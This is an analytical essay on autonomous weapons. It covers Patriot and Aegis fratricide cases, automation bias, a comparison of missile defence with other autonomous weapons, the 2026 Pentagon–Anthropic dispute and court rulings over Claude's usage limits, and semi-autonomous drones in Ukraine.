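| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.4 | 4% |

At an error rate of one in 10,000 flights, nearly a third of the alarms would be false. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But those were two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, a rate that Army investigators called "unacceptable", according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. The 18 per cent figure matters more to a crew looking at a missile symbol, because they need to know how often such a symbol is wrong.

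The table counts each flight as one chance of error, which favours the system because the coalition had about 60 Patriot units and one aircraft could pass several of them. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would still produce two false alarms.

This explains the shootdown of the Tornado better than that of the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the false missile track over Iraq came from interference rather than a misclassified aircraft. The number of friendly flights still mattered, because more jets in the air made it more likely that an interceptor launched at a false track would hit one.

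Patriot would have been much safer in the war it was designed for. The board described its operation as "largely automatic" and its crews as trained to trust the software, which it thought suited a heavy missile attack. In such an attack, most alarms would be real and hesitation could get many people killed.

Patriot did its main job. The nine missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces, and the board judged that Patriot had intercepted eight of them and probably the ninth. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) credits the system with saving many lives. Any fair judgment of the automatic mode has to count the lives saved as well as the three airmen killed.

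### Boredom, trust and lost skill

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." His question reached Hawley, who had been warning the Army about Patriot's automatic mode for more than a decade. Hawley then worked on the Army Research Laboratory's study of what had gone wrong.

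One of the main problems Scharre describes is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Operators have little reason to keep checking a system that has been right for months, and the Army encouraged their confidence. Scharre recounts that the Army's own investigators later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

It is harder to say how much automation bias contributed to the crew's decision to fire on the Tornado. They checked for a friendly reply and had little other information to compare with the computer's classification, so even a crew that doubted the computer might have fired. Their training seems more clearly at fault, since it had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

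Even an operator who distrusts the machine can miss its mistakes through loss of vigilance. Watching a screen on which nothing unusual happens is tiring, and people cannot do it well for long. Automation can make this worse by leaving operators less to do while giving them more indicators to monitor. When something does happen, they take longer to understand it than someone who had been controlling the system all along, and if they have only a minute, they may spend most of it working out what is going on.

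Operators also lose skill when the machine does most of the work, because they get less practice at running an engagement. Yet they need a deep understanding of how the system behaves to step in at the right moment. Simulators help, but instructors find it hard to recreate the extreme situations in which a crew would most need to intervene. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army staffed Patriot units with less experienced crews and trained them less. An Army board later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

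Hawley had an interest in showing that his warnings were right, and two shootdowns are too few to show how much each problem contributed. But he had described the dangers in a 1992 paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper's predictions had come true in Iraq. That is better evidence than an explanation given only after the accidents. He thinks researchers can predict the kinds of error that automation will cause, but not when they will happen or how many there will be.

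He does not want to abolish the automatic mode either. Against a large ballistic missile attack, operators who insist on checking everything may trust the computer too little and lose the battle.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had collected largely correct information about the aircraft, but the crew misinterpreted it.

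The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's recorded data showed an airliner climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending toward them, and one operator had reported a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought this code might have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

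Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, more than three times as long as the Patriot crew had with the Tornado. The inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led Rogers's crew to distort the data unconsciously. The captain of the Sides, a nearby American frigate tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was not a threat.

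Equipment played some part, because the ship's large displays did not show altitude and officers relied on what others called out. But a person decided to fire, based on a false account of the data, and the correct data would have supported holding fire. An automatic system with rules that excluded climbing aircraft with civilian codes would not have fired on the airliner. A system with different rules might have, so the case does not show that automatic fire is safer in general.

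Adding a person to the decision is not enough to prevent these mistakes. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong answer from the computer. The crew of the Vincennes had correct information but still reached the wrong conclusion. A person improves the decision only if they have reliable information, understand it and have time to use it.

### Can better training and equipment restore human control?

Bode and Watts argue that problems like these have become part of normal air defence. They examined the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, as well as the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Iran in 2020. In their account, militaries have gradually handed more tasks to machines and turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. This leaves operators with a job that Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly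 complex", because they do little in a routine engagement but must quickly work out what is happening when the machine is wrong.

More broadly, Bode and Watts argue that decades of this practice have lowered the standard for what counts as human control. Governments came to accept a brief chance for a person to intervene, without ever openly deciding that this was enough. Diplomats might then write that weak standard into a treaty that promises meaningful human control. Bode and Watts want the law to require that operators understand the system and the situation well enough to question the machine's output. They support stringent training but do not expect it to solve the problem.

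The evidence for a decline is weaker than the evidence that operators face a very hard task. Bode and Watts chose four accidents for close study, so their cases cannot show whether automation made such accidents more common. The Vincennes case is hard to explain as automation replacing human judgment, because Rogers made the decision and had good data available. It fits their argument better as an example of how little a person can help when information arrives quickly and in a confusing form.

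Military officials have generally responded that they can fix the faults. The Defense Science Board recommended better friend-or-foe identification, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better links between air defences, and more operator control over Patriot. By December 2004 the U.S. Army was reporting that battalions had satellite radios and that its software classified objects better. The RAF's commander recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. These measures address specific causes of the Tornado's loss and would probably have made it less likely.

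It is less clear that the Army solved the wider problem. Scharre wrote in 2016 that it had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns, but Hawley reported a year later that similar incidents still happened in tests of new Patriot software, especially when crews met unscripted situations. The Army had added lessons from Iraq and taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but it had not substantially lengthened their training, and operators still moved on before they became truly proficient. Scharre doubts that any repair can be complete. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small faults in complex, fast-moving systems will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw.

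Some known faults also go unfixed. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that poor friend-or-foe identification had shown up in many exercises before 2003 and no one had properly fixed it. In December 2024 similar equipment trouble contributed to another shootdown, when the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Navy investigators blamed the captain's decision to shoot, so a human was in the loop whichever Aegis setting the ship was using.

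The ship's identification system had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The ship's data link to other ships and aircraft had also been unreliable. The crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The jet's two airmen ejected before the interceptor arrived, and a second interceptor passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Gettysburg had been with the carrier's group for only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives. Officials said the identification fault affected ships across the fleet.

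Scharre gives a different reason for keeping people involved, which is that they can stop an error from repeating. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, he argues that a Patriot nobody could halt might have kept encountering the conditions that led it to shoot down the Tornado, and fired until it ran out of missiles. In Iraq, people did intervene after each shootdown. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, but Iraq happened to fire no more of them.

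People can also be slow to stop an error. The Gettysburg fired its second missile about a minute after the first, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

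## Does missile defence justify other autonomous weapons?

Even after accidents like these, hardly anyone wants ships to give up their automatic modes. Supporters of other autonomous weapons treat that as a precedent. Their argument has three premises:

1. Governments, and most of their critics, accept missile defences that fire without an operator's order.
2. They accept them because of certain features of the task.
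3. The proposed weapon has the same features.

If all three are true, it would be inconsistent to accept the missile defence and reject the new weapon.

The first premise looks sound, given how mildly even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has judged Phalanx and Iron Dome. It is harder to show why people accept these defences. If Bode and Watts are right, governments simply got used to them. A long-standing practice can also be a bad one. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for most of the twentieth century before most governments agreed to ban them. The precedent is therefore only as good as the reasons behind it, and for missile defence there are seven plausible ones:

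- The computer recognises a target by its physical behaviour, such as its speed and course.
- Few civilian objects nearby look like the target.
- The weapon defends a fixed area, or a single ship, and fires only at what threatens it.
- The crew turns the automatic mode on for a short time.
- A supervisor is watching and can stop it.
- There is no time for a person to approve each shot.
- If the weapon holds fire, the defenders will almost certainly lose the ship or whatever else they are protecting.

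The lack of time and the near-certain loss are reasons to let a machine decide instead of a person. The other five are reasons to expect that the machine will seldom be wrong, or that someone will limit the damage if it is. A new autonomous weapon needs both kinds of reason. Nobody should trust a gun to fire without approval in a crowded street, even if it had to fire within two seconds and a person had no time to approve the shot.

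The accident record supports this list, since Patriot's fatal errors over Iraq happened when many friendly aircraft were flying. Far fewer objects could be mistaken for a missile skimming the open sea.

### Five test cases

The table applies the seven features to five weapons that militaries have built or might build.

| | Drone swarm attacking a ship | Counter-drone fire over a city | Space-based interceptor | Munition that homes on radars | Drone that hunts individuals |
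|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable by physical behaviour | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, by its signal | No |
| Few civilian lookalikes | Usually | No, in peacetime | No | Mostly | No |
| Fixed defended area | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Short activation | Yes | Often not | No | No | No |
| Supervisor can stop it | Yes | Yes, briefly | Barely | Only with a working link | Only with a working link |
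| No time for approval | If many arrive together | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Near-certain loss if it holds fire | Often | Sometimes | Yes, if the missile is real | No | No |

**A drone swarm attacking a ship** is the easiest case. The drones are flying toward a warship, there is usually little civilian traffic around it, and the crew can turn the automatic mode off when the raid ends. The feature most likely to be missing is time pressure, because it depends on many drones arriving together. A captain therefore has good reason to use automatic fire against the swarm, but little reason to leave it on all week. The case also gets harder if the swarm includes uncrewed boats, because a crewed fishing boat can look much like one.

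**Counter-drone fire over a city** also protects a fixed area, but police, photographers and delivery companies may fly small drones there, and birds can produce similar radar tracks. Suppose that 500 harmless drones cross the area each day and the computer misclassifies one in 10,000. It would fire at a harmless drone about every 20 days, and the wreckage and any stray shots would land among people. The case for automatic fire is stronger in a city under nightly attack. The government can ground civilian drones and aircraft, which removes most of the objects that could be mistaken for attacking drones, and falling debris usually does less harm than a warhead that hits a block of flats. These are good reasons to allow automatic fire in wartime Kyiv, but they don't apply to a peacetime airport where someone has seen a suspicious drone.

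The case for acting quickly is strongest for a space-based interceptor. In the earlier example, someone would have 15 seconds to decide whether to fire at a missile while its engines were still burning. But rockets that launch satellites also produce a plume of hot gas as they leave the atmosphere, and some of them are converted missiles. A satellite launcher becomes much easier to distinguish from a missile when it keeps accelerating into orbit, but by then it is too late to hit a missile in its boost phase.

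Countries other than the United States now attempt more than 100 orbital launches a year. If the computer misclassified one launch in 1,000 as an attack, it would shoot down a peaceful rocket about once a decade. Since no country has ever fired an intercontinental missile at the United States, every interception so far would have been a mistake. Defenders of the idea can point to other evidence, such as the launch site and whether the government announced the launch beforehand. Dozens of rockets rising at once from known missile fields would be hard to mistake for anything but an attack. Letting the interceptors fire automatically only in that situation would be much safer, but a person would then have to approve firing at a single missile launched by accident or by a small nuclear power, and would hardly have time to do so.

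**A loitering munition that homes on radars** circles over an area and dives on a radar whose signal matches one in its library. Israel's Harpy has been able to do this for decades. An air-defence radar has a distinctive signal, so this weapon may recognise its targets better than a counter-drone gun does. But it searches for hours, far from anything it is defending, and its owner seldom loses much if it delays an attack. The signal also doesn't show who is standing next to the radar, or whether the enemy has moved it to a hospital roof. The radar may even be friendly. In the 2003 Iraq war, an American pilot attacked a radar that had locked onto him, and it belonged to a US Patriot battery.

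Supporters of the munition can reply that armed forces have fired missiles at radars since the 1960s, and that commanders can confine it to a known battlefield, where an active air-defence radar is almost always a military target. I would not dismiss this reply, because it suggests that a weapon can be acceptable without most of the features of missile defence. But it relies on the munition's own record and the limits on its use, rather than on any similarity to Phalanx.

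**A drone that hunts individuals** lacks nearly all these features of missile defence. No speed or radar signal marks a man as a fighter, and the drone could mistake any other man nearby for its target. The law also forbids attacking a man who has surrendered or been wounded, a problem that does not arise with missiles. Even when the drone hits the right target, it kills a person, whereas an accurate interception usually kills nobody.

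Supporters' best military argument for such a drone is that jamming can cut the link an operator would use to approve the shot. They also make a moral argument, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin has for years, that a machine doesn't panic or seek revenge and can hold fire at the risk of its own destruction. A frightened soldier or an artillery barrage might kill more civilians.

This comparison is the most serious challenge to the list of features. If a weapon killed fewer bystanders than the alternatives, rejecting it because it differs from Phalanx would lead to more bystander deaths. But somebody would have to show that the particular weapon does so in the kind of place where it would be used, and the record of missile defence is not evidence of that. A navy can usually find out whether its gun hit a missile, but it may be very hard to establish who a man in a field was after a strike on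 him.

### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the Pentagon used missile defence as one of its main examples in a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Claude is a large language model, a program that learns to produce language from enormous amounts of data and can carry out tasks when connected to other software. American defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

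Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare," according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

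In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. On surveillance, it argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can infer from scattered data. On weapons, it mainly argued from reliability, saying in a statement on 26 February that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." It had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve the systems, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not oppose such weapons in principle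 and thought they might one day be vital to national defence.

The reliability argument exposes a gap in the argument from precedent, because the seven features mostly describe the task, not the software that performs it. Aegis officers can read the system's rules, and they test those rules against real traffic with the weapons disabled. Nobody can read a language model's rules in the same way, and tests cover only some of the situations it might face. If Claude controlled a ship's gun against incoming missiles in open water, the task would have all seven features, but forty years of using Phalanx would still be weak evidence that Claude could do it safely.

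The Pentagon can reasonably reply that it can test the software itself. According to Lin's order, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies evaluated each new Claude model before anyone used it in operations. A supplier knows how its model tends to fail, but the armed forces know more about the weapon and the battlefield, and both kinds of knowledge are necessary. Amodei's claim was also about the models of early 2026, so better models could make it obsolete.

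### Michael's scenarios

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the talks for the Pentagon. His post makes him one of the officials who review new autonomous weapons. He gave his account of the talks on the *All-In* podcast in March 2026, as SecurityWeek reported in *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

"We need AI for things like Golden Dome," Michael said. He imagined that the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which a human operator might not be able to pick out by eye. He thought letting a machine respond would be low-risk because it would happen in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you." He also described a drone swarm, and a laser that shoots down drones by itself over a base full of sleeping soldiers, and asked who could oppose that.

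If the base is remote, the laser could harm very few people. It would defend a fixed area against uncrewed aircraft, and the Pentagon's directive already exempts most supervised defences of that kind from senior review. Next to a civilian airport, it would have the same problems as counter-drone fire over a city.

The hypersonic missile is less straightforward. A missile launched from China takes roughly half an hour to reach the American mainland, so the 90 seconds must be the time available for a particular shot. If sensors have tracked the missile for twenty minutes and it is descending on Los Angeles, there is little doubt about what it is. If the shot has to come just after launch, the computer must first rule out that it is a rocket carrying a satellite. Michael's description assumes that the object is already known to be "trying to get you", but an interceptor in orbit would still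 have to determine that.

Michael himself says Anthropic offered one exception for the hypersonic missile and another for the drone swarm. He rejected this approach, saying "I can't predict for the next 20 years" everything the military might use AI for. Anthropic has disputed parts of his account and described the protections it wanted as narrow.

In a more damaging story, an unnamed defence official claimed that Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States, and that Amodei had replied, in effect, that it could call Anthropic and they would work it out. The company called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence, according to *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post report carried by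 The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Michael later made a similar claim in a March court declaration. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" for an exception to one of the two limits. The unnamed official dated the missile conversation to January, so the two accounts may describe different exchanges. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

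If Anthropic did ask for a phone call, the Pentagon was right to object, because nobody can negotiate with a supplier in 90 seconds. But Michael and Anthropic agree that the company was willing to allow missile defence. The remaining disagreement was about who would decide on uses neither side had thought of yet.

### Can a contract list the exceptions?

Michael's objection is a good argument against listing particular weapons in a contract. A contract that permits defence against hypersonic missiles and drone swarms does not cover new threats that emerge next year, and a commander should not need to consult a lawyer about whether a gun may be fired.

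A contract could instead describe the kind of use. It might allow any supervised defence of a defined place against uncrewed objects attacking it, which would cover threats nobody has invented yet. The Pentagon's exemption for defensive weapons works similarly. Some cases would still be hard to classify, including the interceptor in orbit, but both sides could settle most of them before deploying the software. Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model, so a disagreement during an attack would not have stopped anything from firing.

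The Pentagon also objected on principle. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February that it would not let any company set the terms for its operational decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, gave a practical reason for this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Thayer argued that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses of software that a mission depends on.

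This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's limits would have hindered missile defence, which the company was prepared to allow.

Parnell also denied that the Pentagon wanted AI for "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement," according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. This may not amount to accepting Anthropic's limit, because "human involvement" can mean only that an officer sends the weapon out. About a week later, Michael said he needed a partner who would work with him on autonomous weapons, because "someday it'll be real".

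Michael added that the military was developing procedures to allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. That is easier to defend than using missile defence to justify autonomous weapons in general, because it requires someone to judge each weapon separately. An "all lawful uses" term leaves that judgment entirely to the Pentagon.

### What other companies accepted

Michael said Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had all agreed to the Pentagon's terms. In February, officials told the Post that all three had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, and that xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems. None of the companies responded to the newspaper's questions.

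OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reportedly agreed between OpenAI and the Pentagon as "safety theater". His description is not neutral, because OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his company's place.

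A commander can be responsible for a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, so a requirement for human responsibility does not mean a person must approve each attack. Terms that permit "all lawful uses" do not require that approval either, because neither American law nor Directive 3000.09 generally requires it. A company that accepts those terms without adding a firmer limit is relying on the Pentagon's policy, which the Pentagon can change.

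### The supply-chain-risk label

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to the company's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

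On 26 February Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He announced the label and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

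Michael gave the written justification a few days later in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited the company's demands in the negotiations, its "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press, and an executive's question about how a contractor had used Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified that operation as the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

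On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to believe he saw the company as a likely saboteur at the time.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Lin, in California, heard the challenge to a label under section 3252, a procurement law. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the Pentagon's use of a broader 2018 law.

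On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic had presented unrebutted evidence that it could not reach, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government had by then largely abandoned its claim about a back door. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

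The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion in detail. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." It accepted that Anthropic might have no way to switch Claude off remotely, but reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions for ever. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic would stop Claude from performing authorised national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

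That concern is more realistic than a sudden shutdown. A future model might fail to act promptly in a rare situation that the Pentagon's tests had missed, and a missile attack could be such a situation. But any supplier's model could fail this way, even if the supplier had agreed to all lawful uses.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion. She thought Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic must accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had argued that the government could simply stop buying Claude if the product did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can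 Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work, even though Lin struck down the other label and the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

Both cases remain open. The government's appeal from an earlier order by Lin was still before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.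 In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

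## The move toward weapons that need no human approval

The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing mostly about weapons that might come later. In Ukraine, both armies already use drones that do part of a pilot's work. Manufacturers and headline writers call many of these drones autonomous, though they differ widely in which decisions they take over from people.

A homing drone keeps flying toward a target that a person chose, even after its radio link fails. A searching drone flies to an area and attacks whatever its software recognises there. Assignment software matches many drones to targets, and may or may not need a person's approval before any of them attacks. Under Directive 3000.09, the homing drone is semi-autonomous and the searching drone is an autonomous weapon, while the assignment software may not count as a weapon.

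### Drones that home on a chosen target

Homing, which engineers call terminal guidance, is by far the best documented of these. An operator marks a vehicle on the video from the drone's camera. Software then looks for the same pattern in each new frame and steers toward it, so the drone can cover the last stretch without a link to the operator. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine, but its *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* adds that such systems typically do not find, select and engage a target entirely on their own.

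A human is still in the loop here, but nobody can cancel the attack once the link is lost. The software can also lose the target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes video from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A miss like that usually only wastes a drone, but beside a crowded road it could kill people nobody had decided to attack.

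### Drones that search for their own targets

The most detailed account of people killed by drones that search for their own targets comes from Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian developer. In June 2026 he described a test from about mid-2024, in which ten small drones flew three to five kilometres to a section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then looked for targets with no communication link to a human. Pilots later sent other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck", he said, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe.

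Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, and the drones sent back no video. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the test, if confirmed, as the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drones found in the area would be dead, but by his own account ten drones hit perhaps three targets. He did not explain what happened to the other drones, or how the software would have recognised a soldier trying to surrender. He also said his side never used the method more widely.

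Ukraine requires a human operator to make the final choice to attack a person with a drone, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. The site also reports that officials were discussing a looser rule with manufacturers.

Russia's V2U is probably the closest thing to a searching drone in regular use. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that the V2U could look for and select targets by itself. Wreckage can show that a drone carries a camera and a capable computer, but not how often it picked a target without help. Ukrainian intelligence also has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

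CSIS calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and writes that Russia is already fielding such systems, but it also writes in the same paper that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. The conflict may come partly from the paper's strict standard, which also requires a drone to plan its own route, navigate without GPS and choose how to strike. A drone could fail that standard and still meet the looser definition in Directive 3000.09.

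The evidence is weaker still for the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had used drones, including the Kargu-2, against retreating troops in 2020. The panel described the weapons as able to attack without a data link, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". The report is decent evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but it did not establish that any Kargu-2 had attacked in that mode or killed anybody. Many newspapers nevertheless described the episode as the first killing by an autonomous drone. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

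### Software that assigns targets

Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians who message a chatbot, according to CSIS. Soldiers also use it to keep drones out of each other's way, to identify friendly forces and to watch live video that AI has analysed. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod, and its drone units already use a program called Glaz/Groza.

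On the published evidence, Delta is a decision-support system. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general quoted by Task & Purpose, says the critical distinction is "between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the ..." and Delta falls in the first category. CSIS forecasts that software of this kind will eventually choose targets and weapons by itself.

CSIS would redefine an autonomous weapon to include any software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. That is sensible if the software can give the order to fire. But CSIS also says the directive should cover any software agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", a much broader category that includes programs that only recommend a target to an officer. Such programs may well need rules, but a review designed for autonomous weapons is an odd way to regulate them.

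Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer goes a step further than Delta by directing drones during an attack. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) reports the company's statement that its drones work out the order in which they attack and adapt when one has a low battery. In a typical mission, one drone scouts and two drop bombs. An operator sets the zone, orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video and can call off the attack. The software divides up the work after a person has approved the target, although the headline suggests that nobody approves the targets.

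A Ukrainian officer said that his unit had used this software more than a hundred times in a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. Most missions involved three drones, but some units had used eight, and tests had involved up to 25.

### Jamming

Jamming is the best reason for removing human approval, because it can make approval impossible. A jammer drowns out the operator's signal at the drone's receiver. In open space, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jamming arrives about 400 times as strong, since (10,000 ÷ 500)² = 400. Hills and the curve of the Earth can also block the operator's signal, especially when the drone flies low. The pilot therefore tends to lose the link when it is most needed, as the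 drone nears its target.

But by that point the pilot has often already chosen the target. Jamming is then a good reason to let the drone finish the attack a person approved, but not to let it choose a different target. An army needs a drone that searches for its own targets only when the link fails before anybody can see what to hit, perhaps because jamming covers a wide area or the target is far behind the front. Requiring human approval in those cases means giving up some attacks, which is a real military disadvantage.

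Russia and Ukraine have also found a way to keep human pilots, despite strong incentives to remove them. The Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that both armies had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025, and concentrated on making more fibre-optic drones instead. These unroll a thin glass cable as they fly, so there is no radio link to jam. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. Recognition software has probably improved since the report.

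A drone searching for targets without a communications link also cannot report its mistakes. In Iraq, commanders restricted Patriot after it shot down friendly aircraft. If ten drones carry the same software and it mistakes a farm vehicle for a military truck, all ten may make that error before anyone hears about the first.

### Speed

The argument from speed is that an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. The argument clearly holds for some missile defence, where a ship may have 17 seconds to launch. Attacks on land usually take longer, and approval is often a small part of that time. The table compares two invented attacks on a parked truck.

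| | Drone team searching for the truck | Fast software, drone already overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Find and identify the truck | 30 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Approve the attack | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Fly to the truck | 8 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Approval as a share of the total | Under 1% | 25% |

Removing approval would save the team in the first column almost no time, but it would shorten the attack in the second column by a quarter, which could matter if the truck is about to drive off. The argument from speed therefore gets stronger as armies automate the other steps. Some people reject it because most strikes are slow, but that may change. Twenty seconds is also very little time to judge who is in a truck.

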